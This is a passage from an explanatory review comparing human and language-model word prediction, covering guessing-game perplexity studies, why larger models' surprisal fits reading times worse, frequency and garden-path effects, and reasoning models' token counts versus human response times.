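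With 50,000 tokens, a player would need to make 50,000 comparisons for each position. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing a few tokens at random, with likely tokens drawn more often, and correcting for how often each comes up. If GPT-2 gives token x a probability of g(x), the average of r(x)/g(x) over many draws approaches the full sum. A token with a one in ten chance of being drawn therefore has its r(x) multiplied by ten each time it appears. Shlegeris and colleagues used a version of this formula whose estimates vary less from sample to sample. They also had to assume that all players assign the same probabilities, since they pooled answers from different people.

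The players knew that one candidate came from a model, which could have distorted their answers. A player who thought GPT-2's suggestions were as good as real text would have had to answer 50% every time. The website corrected for this with a scoring rule that maximised players' expected score when they reported how likely they found each token in its own right, though some players found the rule hard to understand.

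From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. They don't claim to know the human figure precisely. Their error bars reflect only the small number of true tokens in the test, which was 120, and there were other errors in both directions:

- With about ten sampled tokens per position, the method usually misses unlikely tokens that would add a lot to the sum, so it makes any predictor look better than it is. In trials on models whose true loss they knew, the error reached 0.5 bits even with about 40 samples.
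- People are bad at stating probabilities, and the loss punishes this heavily. The most extreme answer available, 99%, means that one token is 99 times as likely as the other, but an absurd continuation may be thousands of times less likely than the true one.

The sampling error probably doesn't undermine the result, since it makes both people's and models' scores look better than they should, and the differences were much larger than 0.5 bits. Poor calibration might, because a player could have a good sense of what comes next and still score badly by estimating the probabilities poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues rounded the models' answers to the same 11 options to make the comparison fairer, but rounding can't correct a player's poor estimates.

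In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues made the stronger claim that people were worse at these comparisons than a model with only two layers. In the version revised after peer review, they compare people with GPT-2 small instead. They also say that some people might beat GPT-2 small or the somewhat larger GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, though probably not models that are much larger.

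### Whole words and whole crowds

In another experiment, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022) had people guess whole words rather than tokens. Participants typed a guess for every word of a half-hour podcast, which was divided among six groups of 50 people. Each group first listened to everything before its own part. The participants were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 36% for GPT-2 and 6% for always guessing "the". The participants could see only the last ten words on the screen, while GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens.

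Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% as the score of a group of 50 people, but it is the average score of individuals. Goldstein and colleagues also report how often people and GPT-2 were right about the same words, and here they appear to count the players' most common guess:

| Who guessed the word correctly | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Both people and GPT-2 | 27.6% |
| Only people | 9.2% |
| Only GPT-2 | 8.4% |
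| Neither | 54.7% |

The players' combined guesses were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 36.0% for GPT-2. GPT-2 did better than the typical player but slightly worse than the crowd. Combining guesses helps because one person's odd guess doesn't count if most of the others agree on the right word. A language model has a similar advantage over any single reader because it learns from millions of writers.

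Language models released after GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict much better than they do. For *Entropy of Ukrainian* (January 2026), Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh had 184 volunteers play Shannon's game on news articles published after the tested models' training data ended. The upper bound for people was 1.20 bits per character. The smallest version of Google's Gemma-3, with 1 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.98 bits per character, and the largest, with 27 billion, had a loss of 0.72.

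The human figure is already generous. Lavreniuk and colleagues removed 30 suspiciously good sessions, because some volunteers said they had been able to look the sentences up, and then dropped the worst 65% of the rest, because many volunteers had little reason to try hard. Without the second step, the upper bound would have been 1.83 bits. They put the lower bound at 0.60 bits, but the formula they give for it produces smaller values than Shannon's. Shannon's formula would give at least 0.76 bits, so even players who always knew exactly how far to trust their guesses would have done slightly worse than the largest Gemma. However, the conditions weren't identical, because the models also saw capital letters and punctuation.

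### Whether people had a fair test

Shlegeris and colleagues first published their results in a blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, and readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the players were beginners. Go programs have beaten players who trained for years and were among the best of a large population, but nobody has trained for years to guess tokens. Shlegeris agreed that it would be interesting to see how good people could get, but he expected even the best to lose to GPT-3 and was unsure whether they would lose to GPT-2. The seven players who practised for five hours are weak evidence for this view, since five hours is very little compared with a career.

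Another reader argued that the game doesn't measure human prediction at all. On this view, the brain constantly predicts language below the level of awareness, and reading a screen, thinking of a word and clicking on it is a much more complicated task than the model's. Reading and writing would then be better evidence of how well people predict, and people were clearly ahead of the models of 2022 at both. The reply was that people call a calculator better at arithmetic even though it receives the numbers directly, and that doing the task better through a suitable interface is what counts in practice.

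The calculator reply works for choosing a predictor, but not for finding out what people know about the next word. There is good evidence that people's brains predict words even when no one asks them to guess. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who only listened to the podcast, and found information about a coming word in the signals up to 800 milliseconds before it began. But nobody can extract a probability for every word from such signals, so they don't show that unconscious prediction would have a lower loss than the typed guesses.

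Writing well is weaker evidence of predicting well than it seems. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to assign the right probability to every continuation other people might write, including whether they choose "big" or "large" and whether they put a comma before "and". Shlegeris and colleagues use this difference to explain how GPT-2 could write worse than people and still predict better.

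### What is left in the models' loss

The experiments leave little of the gap between human and model prediction that Branwen took as a measure of what models had yet to understand. Even if the players' scores understate their ability, there is no good evidence that people predict ordinary text better than GPT-3 did, let alone current models. Much of what models still have to learn may be things no human reader knows.

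Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute language models' advantage over people in predicting the next word mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. In one passage where the next word is "Carrington", an astronomer's name, Llama 3 gives high probabilities to several astronomers' names, including Carrington, but most of the 41 human readers did not guess it. Models also keep an exact record of the text so far, so when a passage repeats, they can give the repeated words a probability close to 1, while people guess them less accurately.

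But a lower average loss doesn't mean that the model is better on every token. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens, a person has half a bit more surprisal than the model on each of 98 routine tokens, and the model has 3 bits more than the person on each of two tokens that require inference. The person's total loss is then 49 − 6 = 43 bits higher, or 0.43 bits per token, even though it was the person who followed the argument. The model's lower average also doesn't refute Branwen's claim about an ideal predictor, because that claim depends on what determines the text and not on how well people can guess it.

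Results from older models showed some signs of such tokens. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of passages where that word is hard to guess without the broader context. OpenAI put human perplexity on it at about 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3, though Shlegeris and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no source for the human figure. In the podcast experiment, the crowd also guessed some words that GPT-2 missed, but Goldstein and colleagues didn't sort these by whether they called for inference, and GPT-2 guessed almost as many words that the crowd missed.

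## Reading times and the rare words that larger models predict too well

Reading times come from people who are simply reading, whereas guessing games give people a task they never otherwise do. Reading times show on which words a model's expectations differ from a reader's, but not how well people predict text overall. For some years, studies found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal values fitted reading times. The relation reversed when researchers tried larger models trained on far more text.

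### How the relation reversed

Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell reported the original pattern in 2018. They compared n-gram models with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time, and found that fit to reading times rose linearly as perplexity fell. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues found much the same in 2020 with a wider range of models, including transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors.

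In 2022 Oh, Clark and Schuler noticed the opposite among the four sizes of GPT-2. The smallest fitted reading times best and the largest fitted them worst. This was a side result in a paper about grammar-based models, and they didn't test its statistical significance. Shain and colleagues also found that the smallest GPT-2 fitted reading times better than GPT-3, which has about a thousand times as many parameters.

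Oh and Schuler (2022) followed this up in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* with 17 models: four versions of GPT-2, five of GPT-Neo and eight of Meta's OPT. They ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Models in the same family differ mainly in size, so size is the most likely cause of any difference in fit between them.

The reading times came from the Natural Stories Corpus and the Dundee Corpus. For Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories, about 10,000 words in all, by self-paced reading, in which they pressed a button to see each word. The Dundee Corpus, which Smith and Levy had also used, contains eye-tracking data from people reading newspaper text. Oh and Schuler left out words at the start and end of sentences, words that readers' eyes had skipped, and button presses that were implausibly fast or slow. That left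 about 770,000 measurements from Natural Stories and 196,000 from Dundee. They explored the patterns in half of each set and reserved the other half for a final test.

For each model they fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the logarithm of each reading time from a weighted sum of factors:

log(reading time) = baseline factors + b × surprisal + error

The baseline factors were the word's length and its position in the sentence. For eye-tracking they also included the length of the last saccade and whether the reader had looked at the previous word. Further terms allowed for differences between participants, since some people read more slowly than others or react more strongly to long words, and for differences between individual words. Oh and Schuler then calculated how much surprisal improved the formula:

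ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

The log-likelihood is higher when the formula makes the observed reading times more probable, so a larger ΔLL means a better fit. The 17 regressions differed only in the model used to calculate surprisal.

In all three families, on both collections, the smallest model fit best, and each larger one fit worse. Fit declined steadily as the logarithm of perplexity fell. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories, which had only four models and was close to significance (p = 0.07).

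Perplexity alone doesn't determine the fit to reading times, though. The two smallest OPT models generally predicted text better than GPT-2 models of similar size, and they also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler suspected this was because OPT was trained on about 180 billion tokens and GPT-2 on only about 15 billion. But GPT-Neo was trained on even more than OPT and did no better.

Pimentel and Meister give figures showing the size of the decline for Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The figures below are improvements in log-likelihood after their correction for the spaces between words, and are best compared within a row.

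| Reading data | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 4.70 | 3.51 | −25% |
| Natural Stories | 4.86 | 2.47 | −49% |
| Provo | 3.69 | 2.36 | −36% |
| Dundee | 1.19 | 0.76 | −36% |

The largest model loses between a quarter and a half of the fit, but its surprisal values still clearly help predict reading times. The fit also doesn't decline with every increase in model size. On Provo, for example, the model with 2.8 billion parameters fitted slightly better than the one with 1.4 billion.

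### Names, nouns and adjectives

To find out which words caused the decline, Oh and Schuler examined the regressions' errors. They labelled each word with its part of speech, whether it belonged to a name, and several features of the sentence's structure. They also removed the terms for individual words, because these had hidden consistent errors on particular words in the regressions with larger models. They then searched for the group of words whose error grew fastest as the models got better at prediction, set that group aside, and repeated the search on the rest.

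Names were among the top two groups for every combination of model family and reading data, and other nouns and adjectives also ranked high. People read all these words more slowly than the regressions predicted, and the gap was wider with larger models. The smallest and largest models in a family typically differed more in average surprisal on these words, by over 2 bits, than on the text as a whole. A few groups defined by sentence structure also ranked high, such as the ends of long embedded phrases, but in Natural Stories most of the words in those groups were nouns or adjectives.

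Oh and Schuler give the example of "Elvis Presley". After "Elvis", a model can predict "Presley" very easily, so the surname has almost no surprisal. But people take longer to process a name like this than a common noun phrase such as "a singer", because the name brings associations to mind. *Analyzing the predictive power of neural LM surprisal*, a talk abstract on the GPT-2 models, reports a related pattern. The larger models gave systematically lower surprisal to rare proper nouns that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, and the regressions with smaller models made smaller errors on words of several tokens.

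Most readers could complete the name "Presley" too, so it is a poor example of superhuman prediction. If they still slow down on it, something other than a failure to predict the name causes the delay. The astronomer's name "Carrington" is a clearer example, because Llama 3 could predict it and most of Oh and Linzen's readers could not. An average over all names combines both kinds of case.

With larger models, the regressions also made worse errors on some function words, such as conjunctions and modal verbs like "could" and "must", but here they predicted reading times that were too long. The models assigned these words similar surprisal, and on modals the smallest and largest differed by less than 1 bit. The errors arose because each regression has to use the same weight b for every word.

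Suppose, to simplify, that people spend an extra 40 milliseconds on a name and 16 on a modal. A small model gives the name 10 bits of surprisal and the modal 4, so a weight of 4 milliseconds per bit predicts both delays exactly. A larger model predicts the name better and gives it only 6 bits, but still gives the modal 4. With equal numbers of names and modals, the weight that minimises the squared error is now about 5.8 milliseconds per bit. The regression then predicts 35 milliseconds for the name, which is too short, and 23 for the modal, which is too long. The error in the modal's predicted delay has grown even though both models predict the word equally well.

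### Sorting the words by frequency

Nouns and adjectives tend to be rarer than function words, so the cause might be frequency rather than grammar. Oh et al. (2024) tested this by sorting the words into fifths by frequency. They also added the Pythia models, for a total of 25 models, and two more sets of eye-tracking data. One set came from 84 people who read short passages of news, science writing and fiction, and the other from 14 people who read all of Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*.

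This time the regressions also included each word's overall frequency. Rare words take longer to read, and a weak model's surprisal values depend a lot on how common each word is. Without frequency in the regression, a small model's surprisal values could fit reading times better just because they reflect frequency. With frequency included, smaller models still generally fitted better on all four collections.

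In each collection, the tendency of models that predict words better to fit reading times worse was strongest for the rarest fifth of words. The models also differed most in surprisal on these words, and the regressions made their largest errors on them. As with the names, people took longer to read these words than the regressions predicted. In the more common fifths, the regressions again erred mainly by predicting reading times that were too long, for the same reason as with the modals.

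"Rare" is a loose description of these words. Oh and colleagues sorted individual reading times by word frequency, rather than sorting distinct words, so the rarest fifth contains a fifth of all the measurements. It must include many ordinary nouns and adjectives as well as names like "Carrington". The finding therefore applies to a substantial part of any text.

In 2021, Oh, Clark and Schuler found a similar pattern with a different kind of model, a grammar-based one that estimated the probability of words from their spelling. It predicted text worse than a version that treated words as whole units, but it fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler suggest that using spelling gave rare words a higher surprisal, closer to the difficulty people have with them.

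### Why the fit peaks after two billion tokens

The Pythia models let researchers follow this process during training. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, and their developers saved copies along the way. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Oh and Schuler measured the fit at each stage. In a talk, *The Bigger-is-Worse Effects of Model Size and Training Data*, Oh (2024) reports that the fit improved until about step 1,000, or two billion tokens, and then got worse, with a steeper decline for larger models.

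This accounts for the conflict between the earlier and later studies. The models of 2018 and 2020 were weak enough that better prediction improved their fit to reading times, while fully trained models like GPT-2 were already past the point where it does. The older pattern still holds for weaker models. Among 104 small and medium-sized models trained from scratch in 13 languages, better prediction went with a better fit in 11 of the languages.

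A model at the peak is still a very poor predictor. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had a loss of 5.43 nats (7.8 bits) per token at step 1,000. Its perplexity was about 230 at that step and fell to 111 over the next thousand. On a standard grammar test, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability, it scored 65% at step 1,000, compared with 50% for guessing.

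The peak at two billion tokens is probably a point where the model's poor predictions of rare words happen to match the difficulty people have with them. It doesn't mean that the model has been trained on about as many words as a person encounters, since two billion tokens are about 1.6 billion words, 16 times the most that an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12.

Oh and colleagues followed the surprisal of each frequency fifth through training, along with the regressions' errors:

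| Training steps | Surprisal | Fit to reading times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highest for the rarest fifth | Poor |
| Up to 256 | Falls mainly for the most common fifth | Improving |
| Up to 1,000 | Falls for rarer words too, with little difference between model sizes | Improving, mostly on rare words |
| 2,000 and later | Larger models pull ahead, most of all on rare words | Declining on rare words, fastest for larger models |

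The values in the first row depend on how many tokens a word has, not on learning. An untrained Pythia model has a loss of about 16 bits on any token, so a three-token word has a surprisal of about 48 bits, and "the", which is one token, has about 16. Rare words tend to have more tokens, so they start with higher surprisal.

The later rows depend on how often each word has appeared in training. By step 1,000, a word that makes up one in a million tokens has appeared about 2,100 times, and one that makes up one in 100 million about 21 times. By the end of training, the counts are about 300,000 and 3,000. The models first learn roughly how common each word is and something about where it occurs, which makes them more like human readers. After that, they keep learning which particular contexts lead to each rare word. Larger models have an advantage here because they learn more from the same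 number of examples, as Kushal Tirumala and colleagues found in 2022.

Surprisal's correlation with judgements of metaphor novelty also rises and then falls during training. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that, for the smallest Pythia model, the correlation rose from 0.22 at the first step to 0.62 at step 128, then fell to 0.46 by step 7,000. Word frequency in the training data had a correlation of 0.63, so even at its peak, surprisal predicted novelty no better than frequency did. Frequency can't fully explain the reading-time results, however, because their peak came later and smaller models kept their advantage when the regression already included frequency.

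Oh and colleagues leave open what the decline implies about readers. Rare words might take extra time for reasons separate from prediction, such as the effort of retrieving them from memory. Or the extra time might be due to prediction, and surprisal from heavily trained models no longer reflects it because those models predict rare words too well.

### What larger models use to predict rare words

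Larger models might be better at predicting rare words because they make more use of much earlier text. Every version of Pythia can in principle use the whole context, but a small one may not have the capacity to learn how a word depends on something hundreds of tokens back. To test this, Oh and colleagues remeasured the fully trained models' surprisal on the rarest fifth of words, giving the models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each word.

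Oh illustrates the method with the sentence "I landed in Frankfurt and took a", which could end naturally with "train" or strangely with "camel". Shortening the context to "and took a" removes the evidence that the speaker is travelling. The rise in surprisal when the context is shortened measures how much the missing words helped the model predict the next word.

Surprisal rose for every model as the context got shorter, and it rose more for larger models, so they had relied more on distant text. But even with nine tokens of context, the larger models still predicted rare words better. Distant context therefore explains only part of their advantage, and the rest comes from stronger associations between a word and the few words before it.

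The test does not show how the model used the words it removes from the context. A name is much easier to predict if it appeared on the previous page, and a model can copy it from there. The model might also use the distant text to infer who is speaking or what the topic is. In both cases, removing the earlier text would raise the model's surprisal.

Limiting the context may also make models fit reading times better. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues found this for English and Japanese in 2022, and Oh and colleagues think this is probably because the models lose these associations for rare words. But *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a Spanish study, found no such benefit. Researchers recorded the eye movements of 45 people as they read passages, and took surprisal values from a multilingual model called mGPT. Each cut in context weakened the effect of surprisal on reading time, although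 some effect remained even with three words of context. The studies used different models and texts, so it isn't clear whether the language is responsible for the different results.

### Replications and challenges

In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested whether larger models fit reading times worse because they had memorised the texts used in the experiments. The Christie novel, for instance, is freely available on Project Gutenberg. A model that had memorised it would have very low surprisal on its rare words, which would be little evidence of how the model predicts new text. They found little overlap between the experimental texts and the training data. When they trained new models on text with any overlap removed, the larger ones still had a worse fit.

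The 2024 study also had statistical weaknesses. It measured errors on the same data it used to fit the regressions, and it ignored spillover from one word to the next. Oh and Schuler (2025), in *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount*, addressed both problems by including the previous word's surprisal, fitting the regressions on about half of the data and measuring the errors on another quarter. They tested four sizes of Pythia at five points in training, using ten measures of reading time from five collections. Once again, model size and the amount of training made the most difference on the rarest fifth of words.

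That study also tested whether adding word frequency to the regression helps more when the surprisal comes from a larger, longer-trained model, as it should if larger models lose the link between rarity and difficulty. It does, and this result supports the frequency explanation regardless of where the boundaries between the fifths lie.

The reversal also appears in brain activity. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, report that surprisal from larger models predicts fMRI measurements, which track blood flow, less well than surprisal from smaller models. This makes it less likely that the result comes from some peculiarity of button presses or eye movements.

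Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times follow simple n-gram statistics more closely than the complex patterns that large models learn, but they say the cause of the decline is not yet fully understood. The tokeniser may also matter. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power*, point out that the way it splits words already carries information about their length and frequency, so two models of the same size can produce different surprisal values just because their tokenisers differ.

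Most of the evidence for the frequency explanation comes from native speakers reading English. Oh and colleagues expect the explanation to hold in other languages if the models are large enough and have enough training data. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, raises the possibility that the effect of model size depends on genre. That would be plausible if names and specialist terms are the main cause of the effect, since newspapers contain many more of them than children's stories.

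### Recalled facts or reasoning

There is strong evidence that greater size and more training improve these model families' accuracy on rare words, but the studies don't show how. Oh and Schuler attribute the improvement to "extensive domain knowledge" and to memorised sequences. They cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that larger GPT-Neo models reproduced more of their training text word for word. This makes memory a likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody had sorted the rare words in the reading studies by what a model needs to predict them.

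Word frequency can't separate words that depend on a known fact from words that depend on an inference. Predicting "Carrington" requires a fact about astronomy, while predicting the culprit's name at the end of a detective story may require an inference from the clues, and both words could fall in the rarest fifth. The reading data include a detective novel of the kind Sutskever had in mind, but its solution has been in print for a century and could have been in a model's training data.

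The results for common words also don't show whether larger models got better at predicting words that need an inference. Some of these words, such as the "No" of the prime-number question and the "she" of the ice cream sentence, would be in the most frequent fifth, where larger models gained least. But few words in that fifth need an inference, so its average would hardly change even if larger models had become much better at predicting them.

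To separate recall from reasoning, researchers would need passages in which the same rare name is predictable from general knowledge in one and only from clues in the text in another. An invented character would be best, because the model could not have read about that person before. The choice of text also matters, because stories, editorials and short articles contain many names and relatively little sustained argument, which gives a model more chances to benefit from knowledge than from reasoning. In mathematical proofs or computer code, scale might improve predictions of quite different tokens.

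## What reading times do not measure

Researchers cannot reliably use reading times to find words that depend on an inference, because readers usually leave a word too quickly to reason about it, and reasoning would not have helped them predict some of the words that delay them most.

### Short sequences predict reading times best

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy used the Provo Corpus, which contains eye-tracking data for 55 short passages, to test their view that reading times follow n-gram statistics. They calculated surprisal for 2,449 words from n-gram statistics alone, using sequences of one to five words. The counts came from six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens.

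Reading time correlated most strongly with unigram surprisal, which depends only on how common a word is, and bigram surprisal, which also depends on the previous word. The correlation fell with each additional word of context.

The amount of data doesn't explain this. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated with reading times slightly better, if anything, when the counts came from larger collections. Only surprisal from longer sequences tended to correlate less well with more data, possibly because larger collections give better estimates of how often those sequences occur. So a predictor can be trained on far more text than any person reads and still fit reading times well, as long as it uses very little context.

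During training, neural language models go through a stage in which their predictions resemble a bigram model's. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two types of network that are not transformers. In all of them, predictions first came to resemble unigram statistics, then bigram statistics, then those of longer sequences, up to five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models.

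Michaelov and colleagues then tried to reproduce the models' log-probabilities with a weighted sum of three simple quantities:

- the word's overall frequency
- its probability given the four words before it
- how similar its meaning is to the average meaning of the words in its context

When the models relied most on frequency, this sum explained 86% to 98% of the variance in their log-probabilities. That share then fell, most for the largest models, but it stayed at or above 50% for every model after the first 128 training steps. The larger Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, when the weights on the three quantities had begun to settle.

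The unexplained half also includes grammar, longer stock phrases and facts, so it isn't a measure of reasoning. The choice of test words also favoured simple statistics. Each word was a single token in an isolated sentence, so a model couldn't have used an earlier paragraph to predict it. The sentences had no capital letters after the first word, which excludes most names.

### Whether readers predict like a bigram model

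The Pythia models fit reading times best at about step 1,000, around when their predictions most resemble bigram and trigram statistics. For each saved copy of a model, Michaelov and Levy correlated its surprisal with n-gram surprisal and with reading times. They then correlated the two sets of results with each other. A value near 1 means that the copies that most resembled an n-gram model also best predicted reading times.

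| Models | Reading data | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pythia | Christie novel | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2 | Christie novel | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone | Christie novel | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These figures are for first-pass duration. They are less conclusive than they look, because any two quantities that rise and fall at about the same point in training will be highly correlated, whatever the reason. The n-gram results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the timing of changes in training. But the best neural models correlated with reading times slightly better than the n-grams did. The neural models may estimate the same short-range statistics more accurately, or they may capture something else that affects readers,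 such as whether a word is related in meaning to its neighbours.

Michaelov and Levy's explanation is that readers don't have time to use much more than short sequences. On average, the eyes spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before first leaving it, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. They therefore estimate that the brain starts preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after the eyes first landed on the previous word.

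At that point the brain is still processing the earlier word. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400 between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a person sees a word, and researchers associate it with activating the word's representation in the brain. They associate later responses with fitting the word into the sentence, or with noticing and correcting a mistake. By contrast, a reader only needs to have identified the first word of a familiar pair to recognise the pair.

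The timing argument applies only to the most recent words. A reader who identified the culprit of a detective story ten pages ago has had plenty of time to form an expectation, so might read the name faster. Michaelov and Levy accept that earlier context can affect reading times, but they don't expect it to add much that researchers can measure in natural text, because writers usually try to be coherent and don't build their sentences around known difficulties.

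People may also use context in ways that don't affect how long they look at a word. Michaelov and Bergen found in 2026 that better language models predict the N400 better, but not reading times. The evidence from brain data is mixed, since Lin and Schuler found that larger models predict fMRI measurements less well. But the N400 result means that a poor fit to reading times isn't good evidence that people ignore what the larger models have learned.

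### Garden-path sentences

Readers do sometimes have to stop and work something out. The sentence about the horse and the barn is a garden-path sentence, one that leads readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give another example: "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most people assume that the girl is feeding a lamb until they reach "was" and realise that someone fed lamb to her. Adding "who was" before "fed" makes the sentence clear from the start. The difference in reading time between the two versions shows how much the wrong interpretation slowed readers down.

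In 2021, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen tested whether surprisal could account for this cost. Their method uses ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows readers down, then applies the same rate to garden-path sentences. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues used it in 2024 in a self-paced reading study with 2,000 participants. In sentences like the one about the lamb, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in the clear version. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher, and in ordinary sentences each bit added roughly 2 milliseconds. Surprisal therefore predicts a delay of

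4 bits × 2 milliseconds per bit = 8 milliseconds

which is nearly 40 times too small. At this rate, a delay of 300 milliseconds would need an extra 150 bits of surprisal. The three words would have to be 2¹⁵⁰ times less likely in the ambiguous version, which isn't a plausible description of anyone's expectations.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that people keep fewer interpretations in mind than a language model does. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 95% to the girl feeding the lamb and 5% to someone feeding lamb to her, and "was" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on the first interpretation and 1 in 5 on the second. The overall probability of "was" is then about 1%, or 6.6 bits of surprisal. For a reader who has dropped the second interpretation, it is 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

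Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea, which they call the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis, using models that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. They varied how many grammatical analyses (parses) the models kept at each word, from 1,000 down to one. The predicted garden-path effects were larger when the models kept only about two to ten, as the hypothesis implies. The effects were smallest with one, because the models' analyses were so poor that "was" had a similarly high surprisal in both versions.

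But under all of these limits, the predicted delays were far shorter than the human ones. This was true even when the researchers removed every analysis that fitted the correct interpretation, because the models still gave the disambiguating word too high a probability on the wrong interpretation. The limits that produced the largest garden-path effects also weren't the best for ordinary sentences, where the fit to reading times improved until the models kept around 25 analyses and then levelled off.

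Timkey, Dillon and Linzen conclude that a full explanation needs something besides surprisal, such as a separate process of reanalysis. An earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and other colleagues supports this. Surprisal could account for the garden-path delay when readers kept reading, but it greatly underpredicted how often they went back to reread.

### Changing the fit without improving prediction

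A model's fit to reading times can also depend on choices unrelated to language comprehension. Oh and Schuler showed this in their study of token granularity by training models with 11 vocabulary sizes, from 256 to 128,000 tokens. A smaller vocabulary makes the tokeniser split more words. With a very small one, "journey" becomes seven tokens while "to" remains one.

They first tested the models before any training, when a word's surprisal depends almost entirely on how many tokens it is split into. These surprisal values still improved predictions of reading times, even though the regressions already included word length and frequency. With a vocabulary size of 4,000, which worked best, the smallest untrained model gave about two thirds of the improvement it gave after training, although it had learned nothing about which words follow which.

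After training, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens gave the best fit on average, better than GPT-2 small, which has about 50,000. Vocabulary size mattered much less for the largest of Oh and Schuler's models, which had 88 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. On garden-path sentences, models with larger vocabularies generally showed a bigger rise in surprisal at the critical word, which may mean that whole-word tokens help a model learn grammar. But changing the vocabulary didn't remove the shortfall, which earlier studies put at one or two orders of magnitude.

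In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on eye-tracking data so that a regression using the models' surprisal values, word length and word frequency would predict reading times more accurately. They repeated this for three collections of reading data and tested each tuned model on all three.

The gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal rose by 2% to 81%, depending on the model and the data. These figures use the models' highest values on the test data, so they somewhat overstate the gain. As the fit improved, the models generally got worse at predicting text. They also did slightly worse on a grammar test and tended to write more repetitively.

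Training a language model on something other than text prediction is likely to make it somewhat less accurate at predicting text. To limit this loss, Kiegeland and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. A stronger penalty reduced the rise in perplexity, but it also reduced the gain in fit to reading times. This is what one would expect if readers' expectations differ from the true frequencies of words in text, because next-token training moves a model towards those frequencies and the tuning moved it back towards readers' expectations.

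### Time spent on solving problems

Response times are a better measure of reasoning when people have to solve a problem before they can answer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares people's response times with the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering the same problems. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing first.

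The study covered seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models. The most demanding was ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. For the model DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation between response time and number of tokens of 0.57 within a single type of problem. The correlation across the seven types was 0.97, though that figure rests on only seven averages.

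These correlations don't show that the extra tokens help the models answer correctly. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote before answering. This made very little difference to its accuracy on five of the six tasks, even though one condition removed the written reasoning altogether. They suggest that the models may have learned to write more about harder problems because their training data contained longer solutions to those problems.

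Hu and Wang defend the comparison. They found that the model's effort setting hardly changes the length of its reasoning on arithmetic, so changing it is a weak test. That finding doesn't explain why the model did nearly as well with no written reasoning. They also compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 cases.

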